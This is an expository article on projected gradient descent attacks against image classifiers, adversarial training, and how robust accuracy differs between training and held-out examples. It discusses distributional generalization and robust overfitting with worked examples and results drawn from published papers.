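# Robustness to projected gradient descent attacks on training points and on held-out points

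## Adversarial examples, the PGD attack and adversarial training

A projected gradient descent (PGD) attack searches for a small change to an input, such as a slight shift in the brightness of an image's pixels, that makes a trained neural network misclassify it. Researchers use the attack both to measure a network's robustness and to generate altered inputs for training a more robust one. The attack requires only the network, an example and the example's correct label, so it can be run on both training examples and held-out examples. Accuracy under attack can differ between the two sets by tens of percentage points. Explaining and closing this gap is a problem of generalization, the relation between a model's behaviour on its training data and its behaviour on new data.

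### Training data, test data and loss

A classifier assigns an input x to one of several classes. Its behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, the parameters θ. Training adjusts these numbers using a training set, which consists of examples that each pair an input x with its correct label y. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the model does on one example. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. This loss is near zero when that probability is near one, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training lowers the average loss in many small steps, each computed on a small random batch of examples.

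Classifiers are meant to work on new inputs, so researchers hold out a test set and use it only for evaluation. They usually assume that the training and test examples are independent draws from one distribution D, so the two sets differ only by chance. Training makes the model's parameters depend on the training examples but not on the test examples, so average performance on the two sets may differ. The generalization gap is this difference, for instance training accuracy minus test accuracy.

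### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input x + δ that lies close to a correctly classified input x but receives a different label from the model. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, add that the notion makes sense only where the model classifies the unperturbed input correctly to begin with. "Close" needs a number. The perturbation budget γ is the largest change δ that the attacker may make, in a stated norm. (Many papers write ε for it, but the literature on privacy uses the same letter for something else.)

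Two norms are common. The maximum norm of δ is the largest absolute value of its coordinates, so a budget of γ lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to γ at once, and the allowed set is a box around x. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates, so the budget limits the combined change across all the pixels, and the allowed set is a ball around x.

A budget of the same numerical size allows very different perturbations in the two norms. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in total. A common budget in the maximum norm is 8/255, which is 8 steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. A perturbation that changes every coordinate by this full amount has a Euclidean length of about 1.74. The public leaderboard RobustBench sets its Euclidean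 budget for CIFAR-10 at 0.5. Bunzel (2026), who took 186 defended models from RobustBench for *VanillaBench*, describes this as the weaker threat.

Ideally, robust accuracy is the share of examples that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) define the corresponding error for the whole distribution D as the probability that the model misclassifies at least one allowed perturbation of a random example. Checking every perturbation is intractable for most networks, so researchers run a particular attack and count the examples that the model still classifies correctly. The resulting score is an upper bound on the ideal figure, because a better attack might cause more errors, and it means little without the attack and the budget used.

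### The PGD attack

To find an adversarial example, an attacker can look for the δ within the budget that makes the loss L(θ, x + δ, y) as large as possible. The parameters stay fixed and only the input moves. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used PGD for this search. Under the maximum norm, their attack proceeds as follows:

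1. Draw a starting perturbation δ at random from the box, each coordinate uniformly between −γ and γ.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the current point, ∇ₓL(θ, x + δ, y). It shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it increases the loss.
3. Keep only the sign of each coordinate of the gradient, multiply by a step size α, and add the result to δ.
4. Project δ back into the box. Any coordinate above γ becomes γ, and any coordinate below −γ becomes −γ.
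5. Repeat from the gradient computation for a chosen number of steps, then return x + δ.

In one line, with Π for the projection, each step is

δ ← Π( δ + α · sign ∇ₓL(θ, x + δ, y) ).

PGD increases the loss, and is called "descent" because it performs gradient descent on the negative of the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size γ from the original input, with no random start.

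For a Euclidean budget, the step follows the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks δ to length γ whenever it is longer. The step size must suit the number of steps. Mądry and colleagues took 100 steps of size 2.5γ/100 in their tests at varying budgets. These steps total 2.5γ, enough to reach the boundary of the allowed set from any starting point inside it and then move along the boundary.

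The number of steps an attack needs depends heavily on the network. On an undefended image classifier trained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, Doldo and colleagues found that the attack succeeded on half of the images within three steps at a budget of 4/255. When the network has a defence, some images need thousands of steps, and long-standing advice is to allow at least 1,000. For images that withstand the attack, much of this computation is wasted, because δ often ends up alternating between two points on the edge of the box as each step takes it outside and the projection brings it back. With a fixed step size and no momentum, a δ that recurs once will recur forever, so the attack can stop there without changing the result.

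### Two steps by hand

A linear classifier with two inputs is small enough to attack by hand. In this example, the score is s = 2x₁ − x₂, and the classifier predicts class +1 when s is positive and class −1 when it is negative. The input x = (0.50, 0.40) has correct label +1 and a score of 0.60, so the prediction is right. The loss is the two-class cross-entropy, which is ln(1 + exp(−s)) for an example of class +1.

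This loss rises as the score falls. The score falls when x₁ decreases or x₂ increases, so the sign of the loss gradient is (−1, +1) everywhere. In this example, the budget is γ = 0.25 in the maximum norm, the step size is α = 0.20, and the random start is δ = (0.10, −0.05).

| Stage | δ | x + δ | Score | Loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed input | (0, 0) | (0.50, 0.40) | 0.60 | 0.44 | +1 |
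| Random start | (0.10, −0.05) | (0.60, 0.35) | 0.85 | 0.36 | +1 |
| After step 1 | (−0.10, 0.15) | (0.40, 0.55) | 0.25 | 0.58 | +1 |
| Step 2, after projection | (−0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.65) | −0.15 | 0.77 | −1 |

The random start happens to be worse for the attacker than the original input. The first step stays inside the box, so the projection changes nothing. The second step leads to (−0.30, 0.35), which exceeds the budget in both coordinates, so the projection moves it back to the corner (−0.25, 0.25). The prediction is now wrong. A third step would end at the same corner.

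For a linear classifier, this corner is also the true worst case. A budget of γ in the maximum norm can lower the score by at most γ times the sum of the absolute weights, here 3γ, so any budget above 0.20 can cause this example to be misclassified. Under the Euclidean norm, the distance to the decision boundary is the score divided by the length of the weight vector, 0.60/√5, or about 0.27. The example would therefore remain correctly classified under a Euclidean budget of 0.25, but not under a maximum-norm budget of the same size. Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen (2020), in *Quantifying the Preferential Direction of the Model Gradient in Adversarial Training*, use a similar distance formula for networks that are approximately linear near x, and take the distance as the measure of robustness at a point.

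Deep networks are nonlinear, so the gradient can change direction with every step. PGD therefore recomputes the gradient at each step, and so usually finds a higher loss than FGSM.

### The min-max objective and the training loop

Mądry and colleagues placed attack and defence within a single optimization problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ γ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The expectation E is an average over examples (x, y) drawn from D. The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the worst allowed perturbation of each example for fixed parameters. The outer minimization is training, which finds parameters that keep the loss small even under the worst perturbation. This objective is attractive because it does not depend on a particular attack. If its value is close to zero, then with rare exceptions no perturbation within the budget can fool the model, whatever method produced it.

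The expectation over D cannot be computed, though, so training uses an average over the training set instead. A low average on the training points does not guarantee a low average on new samples from D.

Adversarial training approximates the objective by repeating two steps for each batch of training examples. It first runs PGD against the current parameters and replaces every input with its perturbed version, then takes an ordinary training step to lower the loss on the perturbed inputs. Because training changes the parameters, the old perturbations become outdated, so the attack starts afresh each time an example is used again. Mądry and colleagues used one random start per example and saw no benefit in using several, because every pass over the data brings a new one.

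The training step treats δ as fixed, but the worst δ shifts as θ changes, so it is not obvious that this loop lowers the inner maximum. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimization, justifies it. For a smooth loss, stepping against the gradient of L at an exact worst-case perturbation also lowers the inner maximum, provided that this gradient is not zero. Intuitively, close to the current parameters, the maximum behaves like the loss at its current maximizer.

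Neither condition holds exactly for a neural network. Common components such as rectified linear units put kinks in the loss, and PGD finds local maxima instead of the global one. Mądry and colleagues argued that the kinks form a set of measure zero, and that a local maximum is the global maximum of some smaller region, to which the theorem applies. This is more a plausibility argument than a proof. Better support comes from their experiments, in which the adversarial loss on training examples fell steadily.

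### How reliably PGD solves the inner problem

The loop depends on PGD finding perturbations that are close to the worst available. The loss has many local maxima inside the box, so an unlucky start could in principle leave the attack at a low one. Mądry and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits, by restarting PGD from random points around the same image. Across 20 runs per image, the loss rose quickly and then levelled off at similar values. For five examples from each collection, they ran 100,000 restarts, and the final losses fell within a narrow range, without outliers. This was true of both standard and adversarially trained networks, though the losses were much lower for the adversarially trained ones.

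The endpoints were about as far apart as random points in the box, and the angles between them were near 90 degrees, so PGD had reached many separate maxima of almost equal height. From this the authors conjectured that no attack relying on gradients of the loss would do significantly better than PGD, and that a network robust to PGD would therefore be robust to all such attacks. They acknowledged that there could still be isolated, much higher maxima that gradient methods rarely find. The images came from the evaluation sets, so the evidence on restarts concerns held-out points. However, five images per dataset is a small sample, and PGD can miss adversarial examples, as it did on their own MNIST network when perturbations were limited by Euclidean distance.

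### Robust accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1, at γ = 0.3 in the maximum norm, using 40 PGD steps of size 0.01. The network classified 98.8% of unperturbed test images correctly. Its robust accuracy was 93.2% under the 40-step attack from a single start, and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts, the strongest attack in the comparison. Part of this success is specific to MNIST, whose digit images are almost purely black and white. The network's first layer had learned to threshold the pixels, which erases many small changes.

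CIFAR-10 was harder. The budget was 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, and PGD training used 7 steps of size 2. The test accuracies below are percentages for the wider of two residual networks, after standard training and after training on each kind of attack.

| Training method | Unperturbed images | FGSM attack | PGD attack, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 |
| On FGSM perturbations | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
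| On PGD perturbations | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 |

A network trained on FGSM perturbations classified almost all FGSM examples correctly but no PGD examples. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to the network overfitting to the restricted set of perturbations that the single-step attack generates. PGD training made the network considerably more resistant to attack, but lowered its accuracy on unperturbed images by about eight percentage points.

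The 45.8% figure is for an attacker with full access to the network. When the attacker computed 7-step perturbations on an independently trained copy and transferred them, accuracy was 64.2%, compared with 50.0% for the same attack run directly on the network. Accuracy also depended on the perturbation budget. It was equal or higher at budgets below the one used in training, but at larger budgets it declined gradually on CIFAR-10 and dropped sharply on MNIST.

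These scores are now of historical interest. The best CIFAR-10 model in the RobustBench entries that Bunzel compiled reaches 75.28% at a budget of 8/255 under AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues obtained a slightly lower 74.97% with the help of generated training images.

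### Robustness on the training set

All the accuracies above were measured on test images. For the training examples, Mądry and colleagues reported the adversarial loss, which is the average cross-entropy on the perturbed inputs used in training. On CIFAR-10, this loss was 1.11 for the smaller network and 0.0218 for the wide one.

The second value, an average loss of 0.0218, is low enough to imply a high robust accuracy on the training inputs. If a model misclassifies an input, it gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that input is at least ln 2, about 0.69. Since 0.0218 is about 3% of 0.69, the wide network must have classified roughly 97% or more of the perturbed training inputs correctly under the attack it trained against. A stronger attack might lower that accuracy somewhat.

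Widening the network cut the adversarial training loss by a factor of about fifty, but robust test accuracy under 20-step PGD rose only from 43.7% to 45.8%.

Schmidt and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the earlier paper, investigated the discrepancy. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 in the same way and reported that it fully fitted the training set even against the adversary. Its robust accuracy on test images was 47%, about 50 percentage points lower. The robust generalization gap is this difference between robust accuracy on the training set and on the test set under the same attack. The network still did well on unperturbed test images, so the shortfall arose mainly under attack. This surprised the researchers because well-tuned convolutional networks rarely overfit much on standard image datasets. On MNIST, the same procedure gave a robust accuracy of around 90% with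 only a small gap between training and test error, so the size of the gap depends on the data as well as the training method.

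## Robustness as a property function, and what it means for its distributions to match

The robust generalization gap compares two averages, which can hide differences between the sets of images. Two sets can have the same robust accuracy even though the images in one lie much closer to a misclassification. In *What You See is What You Get*, Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022) compare whole distributions instead. They treat robustness to PGD as a number determined by an example and a trained model, and ask when this number has the same distribution on training examples as on unseen ones.

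### The PGD property function

Let z = (x, y) stand for an input together with its label, and θ for a model's parameters. A property function π takes the pair (z, θ) and returns a number, or a list of numbers of fixed length. For robustness to PGD, Kulynych and colleagues use

π(z; θ) = ℓ(A_θ(z); θ),

where A_θ(z) is the perturbed example that the attack produces from z, with its label unchanged, and ℓ is the model's loss on that example. The subscript θ is there because the attack follows the gradients of one particular network, so the same photograph generally leads to a different perturbed image for each network. Their other property functions include the loss on an input after random noise has distorted it, and the change in a prediction when a person's sensitive attribute takes a different value.

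The formula defines a specific function only once the norm, the budget γ, the step size, the number of steps and the number of restarts are fixed. A 7-step attack and a 20-step attack give different property functions, and a comparison between training and test examples must use the same one for both. Because the attack starts from a random point, two runs on the same example can return different losses. Fixing the seed removes this randomness. Drawing a fresh start for every example also works, as long as the draws do not depend on which set the example came from.

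Besides the loss, an attack can yield the 0/1 error, which is 1 if the model misclassifies A_θ(z) and 0 otherwise. Its average over a set is one minus the robust accuracy on that set. A finer measure is the smallest successful perturbation, found by running the attack at increasing budgets and recording the first budget that produces an error. This value is zero for an example that the model gets wrong without any attack, and all examples that the model classifies correctly at every budget get the same maximum value. For the linear classifier s = 2x₁ − x₂ at the point (0.50, 0.40), where PGD caused an error in two steps, the 0/1 error at a maximum-norm budget of 0.25 is 1, the loss is 0.77 and the smallest successful perturbation is 0.20.

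The smallest successful perturbation covers all the tested budgets, since the share of examples with a value above γ is the share that withstand the attack at every budget up to γ. The 0/1 error covers only one budget. The loss shows how confidently the network errs, but does not always determine whether it errs. With two classes it does, because an error means a loss above ln 2, or about 0.69. With ten classes, a loss of 0.92 means the network gave the correct label a probability of 0.4, which may or may not be the highest. A property function can return both the loss and the 0/1 error as a list if both are needed.

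### Tests on inputs and predicted labels

The idea of comparing distributions came partly from work on undefended networks. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) relabelled every CIFAR-10 image as either an animal or an object. They then changed the label of each cat in the 50,000-image training set to "object" with probability 30%. Cats make up a tenth of the images, so about 3% of all labels were wrong. They trained a wide residual network on this set until it fitted every training label, including the wrong ones.

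The network classified roughly 30% of the test cats as objects, while its predictions for other animals were largely unaffected. This happened even though there was little noise and no label identified a cat as a cat. The test error alone would not have revealed this pattern. The network had reproduced, on new images, the relation between kind of animal and label that it had fitted in training.

Nakkiran and Bansal describe such behaviour with test functions, which take an input x and the classifier's predicted label ŷ and return a value between 0 and 1. Ordinary generalization requires the mean of a single test function, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, to be nearly the same on the training and test sets. Distributional generalization requires this of a whole family of test functions, which might include one that is 1 when x is a cat and ŷ is "object". They conjecture that networks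 with no training errors satisfy the requirement for every feature that the same kind of network could learn to recognize from the same number of examples.

Distributions can match in this way even when a network makes many errors. AlexNet, an early convolutional network, classifies only 56.5% of ImageNet test images correctly, though it separates dogs from everything else with 98.4% accuracy. Terriers make up 22.4% of the dogs, and AlexNet labels 20.9% of the dogs as terriers, though often the wrong dogs. A fully connected network, however, which cannot reliably tell cats from dogs, does not reproduce the cat errors. Ensembles do not reproduce them either, because a vote among many networks tends to recover the most likely label, which for a cat is still "animal".

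The test functions receive the predicted label but not the label recorded for that particular image, so the proportions of predicted labels can match on training and new images even when the rates of agreement with the recorded labels differ. Suppose that new cats also have a 30% chance of carrying the label "object". On the training set, the network's prediction agrees with the recorded label for every cat. On new cats, the prediction and the recorded label are each "object" about 30% of the time, but the noise in the recorded label is independent of the prediction, so they disagree on 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the cats.

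A test function needs the classifier's parameters, as well as the recorded label, to calculate the outcome of a PGD attack. The linear classifiers s = 2x₁ − x₂ and s′ = x₁ − x₂ both predict +1 at the point (0.50, 0.40), so any function of x and ŷ returns the same value for both. But in the maximum norm, a perturbation of about 0.05 can change the prediction of s′, while no perturbation below 0.20 changes that of s. At a budget of 0.10, PGD therefore succeeds against s′ and fails against s.

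In *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks*, a study of privacy, Kulynych, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) use property functions that take the model itself as an argument and can return its loss, prediction or gradient at an example. They compare the distribution of each property on training examples and on new ones, because a difference can help an attacker guess which records were in the training set. They describe this work as concurrent with Nakkiran and Bansal's. Kulynych and Nakkiran then worked together on *What You See is What You Get*, which combines the two approaches and includes the loss after a PGD attack among its property functions.

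### The definition and its total-variation form

Distributional generalization, as Kulynych and colleagues use the term, is an attribute of a training procedure rather than of a single network. It involves an imaginary experiment:

1. Draw a training set S of n independent examples from the distribution D.
2. Run the training procedure on S to obtain parameters θ.
3. Choose an example z, either at random from S (the training side) or as a fresh draw from D (the test side).
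4. Record the pair (z, θ).

Repeating the experiment with a new training set each time gives a distribution of pairs, P₁ on the training side and P₀ on the test side. The procedure satisfies distributional generalization at level τ if, for every function φ(z; θ) with values between 0 and 1,

| E₁[φ(z; θ)] − E₀[φ(z; θ)] | ≤ τ,

where E₁ and E₀ are averages under P₁ and P₀. The function φ can be anything. It may run PGD on z against the network with parameters θ and return the 0/1 error. It may also involve a calculation that nobody could carry out in practice, such as an exact search for the worst perturbation.

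An equivalent form uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

d_TV(P₁, P₀) = max over events K of |P₁(K) − P₀(K)|.

When the possible outcomes form a finite list, this distance equals half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. The definition above is equivalent to d_TV(P₁, P₀) ≤ τ. One direction is immediate, because every event corresponds to a function φ that is 1 when the event occurs and 0 otherwise. For the other direction, the difference in means is largest when φ is 1 wherever a pair is more likely under P₁ than under P₀, and 0 everywhere else. This φ is the indicator of an event, so allowing values between 0 and 1 does not increase the maximum difference.

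### Why closeness passes to every property

If the distributions of pairs are close, so are the distributions of anything computed from the pairs. Take a property function π and a set of values K, such as all losses above 2. The pair (z, θ) alone determines whether π(z; θ) lies in K, so the probabilities of this event under P₁ and P₀ differ by at most τ. Since this holds for every K, the distribution of π on training examples is within total variation distance τ of its distribution on unseen examples. The bound holds however long the calculation is, even for a thousand PGD steps with twenty restarts, and independent random starts cannot increase the distance.

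Ordinary generalization lacks this feature. Cummings, Ligett and colleagues (2016) point out in *Adaptive Learning with Robust Generalization Guarantees* that a model's training error can be close to its true error even if its parameters encode the entire training set. An analyst can then extract the encoded examples and construct a new function that overfits to any degree. Adversarial training shows a less dramatic version of this problem. A PGD attack is a further calculation on the trained network, and Schmidt and colleagues' network performed well on unperturbed test images but not under this attack.

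A model that stores its training set violates distributional generalization. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, stores the training examples in its parameters. Let φ be 1 if z is among the stored examples and 0 otherwise. The mean of φ is 1 on training points and, for photographs, practically 0 on test points, so τ is about 1 however accurate the classifier is.

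The guarantee covers only properties that depend on z and θ alone. It does not cover the distance from z to the closest training example, which is zero for every training example and usually positive for a new one, even when θ reveals nothing about the training set. It also excludes some attacks for the same reason. If an attacker computes perturbations on a second network trained on the same data and transfers them to the first, the outcome depends on the training set through both networks, so the definition would have to hold for the two sets of parameters jointly.

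The implication runs in one direction only, so a close match for the 0/1 error at one budget does not establish a match for the loss, or for attacks in another norm. Experiments also cannot confirm a small τ, because that would require trying every φ. Kulynych and colleagues acknowledge that the exact distance cannot be determined in practice and, like Nakkiran and Bansal, use a limited set of test functions. Each test function gives a lower bound on τ, apart from sampling error. If a training procedure typically produces a gap of 50 percentage points in robust accuracy, its τ is at least 0.5.

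### Calculating the distance

Three invented cases show how the distance behaves.

| Property after a PGD attack | Training examples | Unseen examples | Difference in means | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0/1 error | 0 for 90%, 1 for 10% | 0 for 50%, 1 for 50% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Loss, exact values | 0.5 for all | 0.1 for half, 0.9 for half | 0 | 1 |
| Loss, in low, medium and high bins | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | depends on the values within bins | 0.3 |

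Robust accuracies of 90% on training points and 50% on held-out points correspond to error probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5. No event differs in probability by more than 0.4 between the two sets, so the total variation distance between their 0/1 errors is 0.4. For any property that takes only the values 0 and 1, this distance equals the absolute difference in means, as Kulynych, Yaghini and colleagues show for the 0/1 loss. The robust generalization gap therefore already compares distributions, but only for this one property at one budget.

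With the exact losses, both means are 0.5, but the training and unseen examples have no loss value in common. The event "the loss is 0.5" has probability 1 for training examples and 0 for unseen ones, so the distance is 1, the largest possible. In a two-class problem, the network would classify every training example correctly under attack, because their losses are all below 0.69, but it would misclassify the half of the unseen examples that have a loss of 0.9. Robust accuracy would drop from 100% to 50% even though the average losses are equal.

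For the binned losses, the absolute differences are 0.3, 0 and 0.3, and half their sum is 0.3. Total variation ignores how far apart two values are, so if every training loss were 0.500 and every test loss 0.501, the distance without bins would again be 1. Recorded losses also almost never coincide to the last decimal place, so comparing exact values would give a distance near 1 even between two halves of the same test set. Binning removes this artefact, but it can also hide real differences. The binned loss is a function of the exact loss, so the distance between the true binned distributions can be smaller than the distance between the exact ones but never larger.

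### Close distributions with different means

A small total variation distance limits how often outcomes differ between training and unseen examples, but not by how much. Suppose the loss after PGD is 0.1 for every training example and for 99% of unseen examples, and 50 for the remaining 1%. The total variation distance is 0.01, but the mean loss is 0.1 on training examples and about 0.6 on unseen ones. If the rare value were 500 instead of 50, the difference in means would be about 5, but the distance would still be 0.01.

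This is possible because cross-entropy has no upper limit, whereas the definition restricts φ to values between 0 and 1. If a property lies between 0 and some bound B, dividing it by B puts it in that range, so the two means differ by at most Bτ. This guarantee doesn't hold for an unbounded property. Adversarial losses are especially prone to this problem because a confident error under attack has a very large loss.

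A simple remedy is to cap the loss. If every value above 5 counts as 5 and τ is 0.01, the means of the capped loss differ by at most 0.05. Robust accuracy needs no cap, and in the example it differs by only one percentage point. Adversarial training, however, minimizes the average of the uncapped loss. A low average on the training set and a small τ imply that few unseen examples have a high loss, but the average loss over all unseen examples can still be high.

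### A match between poor results

Two distributions can match because robustness is equally poor on training and held-out points. The ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a robust test accuracy of 3.5%. Ordinary training doesn't protect the training images either, so robust accuracy on them is probably also near zero. If it were 5%, the distance for the 0/1 error would be only 0.015, but this close match would be useless because the network is not robust on either set. In the extreme case, a training procedure returns the same parameters whatever the training data. Training examples and new examples then have exactly the same relation to θ, so τ is zero.

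The match for an ordinarily trained network would also depend on the budget. At 8/255 the attack succeeds on almost every image, so training and test error can differ only slightly. As the budget shrinks towards zero, the 0/1 error approaches the error on unperturbed images, which is small but positive on the test set and would be zero on a training set that the network had fitted exactly. The gap could be larger at budgets in between. The distribution of the smallest successful perturbation would show such a gap, but robust accuracy at 8/255 would not.

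A match is therefore useful only if the model also performs well on the training set. On average over training runs, robust accuracy on unseen examples is at least robust accuracy on training examples minus τ. If average robust accuracy is 90% on the training set and τ is 0.05, the average on unseen examples is at least 85%. Kulynych and colleagues base a design principle on this inequality. A developer obtains the desired behaviour on the training data and uses a training method with a small τ, such as a differentially private one, so that the behaviour carries over to new data.

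Standard image datasets appear to allow high robustness on training and held-out points at once. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the maximum-norm distance from images to the closest image of a different class. In CIFAR-10, the smallest such distance was 0.212 between two training images and 0.220 between a test image and a training image. Both are about seven times the usual attack budget of 0.031.

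Yang and colleagues also prove that, if all classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the closest member is correct under every perturbation of size up to r. Such a perturbation leaves an input within r of its own class and at least r from every other, so the assignment is still correct (apart from possible ties at exactly r). The members of a class here are all the images that could occur in it, not just those in the training set, so the theorem shows that a suitable classifier exists but not how to learn it from 50,000 images. The networks they trained with adversarial training and two related methods had large gaps between training and test accuracy under attack. They attribute the shortfall to current training methods rather than to a conflict between accuracy and robustness in the data.

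### A match that holds only on average

The definition also has a weakness that does not depend on the level of robustness. Kulynych and colleagues describe an artificial training procedure for two-class problems. With probability 1/2, it returns a classifier that makes no errors on the training set, and otherwise it returns one that misclassifies every training example. Both classifiers have an error close to 1/2 on new examples, no better than chance. The procedure nevertheless satisfies distributional generalization with τ = 0.

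A lookup table shows roughly how this can happen. Suppose all possible inputs are equally likely, and their number far exceeds the square of the number of training examples. The classifier is a table with one label for every possible input. The procedure that fills it in tosses one coin for all the training examples, entering their correct labels on heads and wrong labels on tails. It chooses every other label with a separate coin toss.

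Suppose we see one example together with the finished table. The table's label for it is correct with probability 1/2, whether the example comes from the training set or is new. Nothing in the table marks the training examples, and their labels are hard to pick out among the huge number of random ones. The distance between P₁ and P₀ is therefore tiny, though not exactly zero in this simplified version.

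Someone who ran such a procedure once and found no training errors would expect few errors on new data, and would be wrong by 50 percentage points. In the other half of the runs, the discrepancy has the opposite sign, so the two cancel in the average. No choice of φ can reveal the problem, because φ takes one example at a time, and the problem is that the training examples are either all right or all wrong together. Robust accuracy could behave the same way, at 100% on the training set in half of the runs and 0% in the other half, but 50% on unseen examples in every run. Adversarial training is unlikely to do this, since it pushes robust training accuracy up in every run, but a definition that is supposed to guarantee good behaviour should still exclude it.

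### Stronger definitions

For a single training run and a test function φ, let g be the mean of φ over the training set minus its mean over the distribution D. Distributional generalization limits the absolute value of the average gap, |E[g]| ≤ τ. Strong distributional generalization, which Kulynych and colleagues introduce to deal with the artificial procedure, limits the average of the absolute gap:

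E[ |g| ] ≤ τ for every φ.

Positive and negative gaps can no longer cancel. If φ is the classification error, g is about −1/2 in half of the artificial procedure's runs and about +1/2 in the other half. The average of g is zero, but the average of |g| is about 1/2, so the procedure fails the strong definition at any level much below 1/2.

The strong version also limits how often individual runs can have a large gap between robust training accuracy and robust accuracy on the whole distribution. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with average τ exceeds λτ with probability at most 1/λ. If strong distributional generalization holds at τ = 0.02, the gap exceeds 10 percentage points in at most one run in five, and 20 points in at most one in ten.

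Cummings and colleagues had earlier proposed a definition that deals with individual runs directly. They call it "robust generalization", which is confusing here because it has nothing to do with perturbed inputs. "Robust" means that the guarantee survives any further calculation on the output of training. Their definition involves an adversary who receives this output and looks for a function whose average over the training set differs from its average over D by more than a tolerance a. A training procedure qualifies if, for every distribution and every adversary, the search succeeds with probability at most η. Kulynych and colleagues restate the condition with test functions:

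Pr( |g| > a ) ≤ η for every φ.

The two forms express the same idea because φ may depend on θ in any way, so it can include whatever an adversary, such as a researcher running PGD, would do with the trained model.

The high-probability condition implies strong distributional generalization at level a + η, because |g| is at most a except with probability η, and never exceeds 1. With a = 0.05 and η = 0.01, the level is 0.06. The converse guarantee, from Markov's inequality, is much weaker, since a level of 0.06 ensures only that the gap exceeds 0.30 in at most one run in five. The high-probability version is therefore the most informative for someone who trains a single network, as is usual. Nakkiran and Bansal mention that most of their experiments train one classifier, although their formal definition requires a new one for each sampled example. Kulynych and colleagues mainly use the average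 version because it is simpler and gives bounds that do not depend on the number of training examples. They add that results for it often extend to the stronger definitions.

Small groups of examples need a separate condition. Let φ be 1 if z is a cat and PGD makes the network misclassify it, and 0 otherwise. The means of φ on training and held-out points differ by at most τ. But cats are only a tenth of CIFAR-10, so robust accuracy among cats can differ by as much as 10τ, or 50 percentage points when τ is 0.05. For a group with a share q of the data, the limit is τ/q, which is no restriction once q is smaller than τ. Kulynych and colleagues therefore define a subgroup version, in which the average difference must stay within τ inside every group with at least one member in the training set. At τ = 0.05, this would limit the average gap for cats to 5 points.

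## How far robustness differs between training and test points

During adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through and then declines, while robust accuracy on training images continues to rise. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, call this robust overfitting. They observed it on four image datasets, under both the maximum and the Euclidean norm, and with three kinds of adversarial training. In standard training, by contrast, a network that keeps training after it has fitted every training image usually does no worse on ordinary test images.

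### Learning curves under adversarial training

The four collections were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes), SVHN (digits from photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet. Most of the networks were 18-layer residual networks, but the main CIFAR-10 result comes from a wide residual network. Training on CIFAR-10 ran for 200 epochs (passes over the data). The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, started at 0.1 and fell by a factor of ten after 100 epochs and again after 150. Training and evaluation both used a PGD attack with 10 steps of size 2/255 and a maximum-norm budget of 8/255.

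Robust test error (100% minus robust accuracy) fell to 43.2%, its lowest value in the run, shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. Robust training error kept falling, so the robust generalization gap widened in the later epochs. Error on unperturbed test images fell slightly over the same period, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so ordinary test accuracy did not reflect the loss of robustness.

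The table below compares the best checkpoint (the saved copy of the network with the lowest robust test error) to the average over the last five epochs. All figures are percentages.

| Collection | Norm and budget | Robust test error, best checkpoint | Robust test error, end of training | Error on unperturbed test images, best checkpoint and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Maximum, 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 10.2, 10.0 |
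| SVHN | Euclidean, 128/255 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 7.2, 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Maximum, 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 13.9, 13.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean, 128/255 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 11.3, 11.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Maximum, 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 47.3, 45.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Euclidean, 128/255 | 56.8 | 62.5 | 37.5, 39.9 |
| ImageNet | Maximum, 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 37.0, 50.5 |
| ImageNet | Euclidean | 63.0 | 94.8 | 40.1, 63.2 |

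Robust test error rose in every case. On the three smaller datasets, it rose more under the maximum norm than under the Euclidean norm. The ImageNet results need more caution because Rice and colleagues continued training robust networks that another group had released. The maximum-norm network's robust test error fell from 66.4% to 62.7% and then rose, with large swings between epochs. Error on unperturbed images also rose steeply, so these networks became worse in general, not only under attack. The paper gives three different values for the Euclidean budget on ImageNet, so the table omits it.

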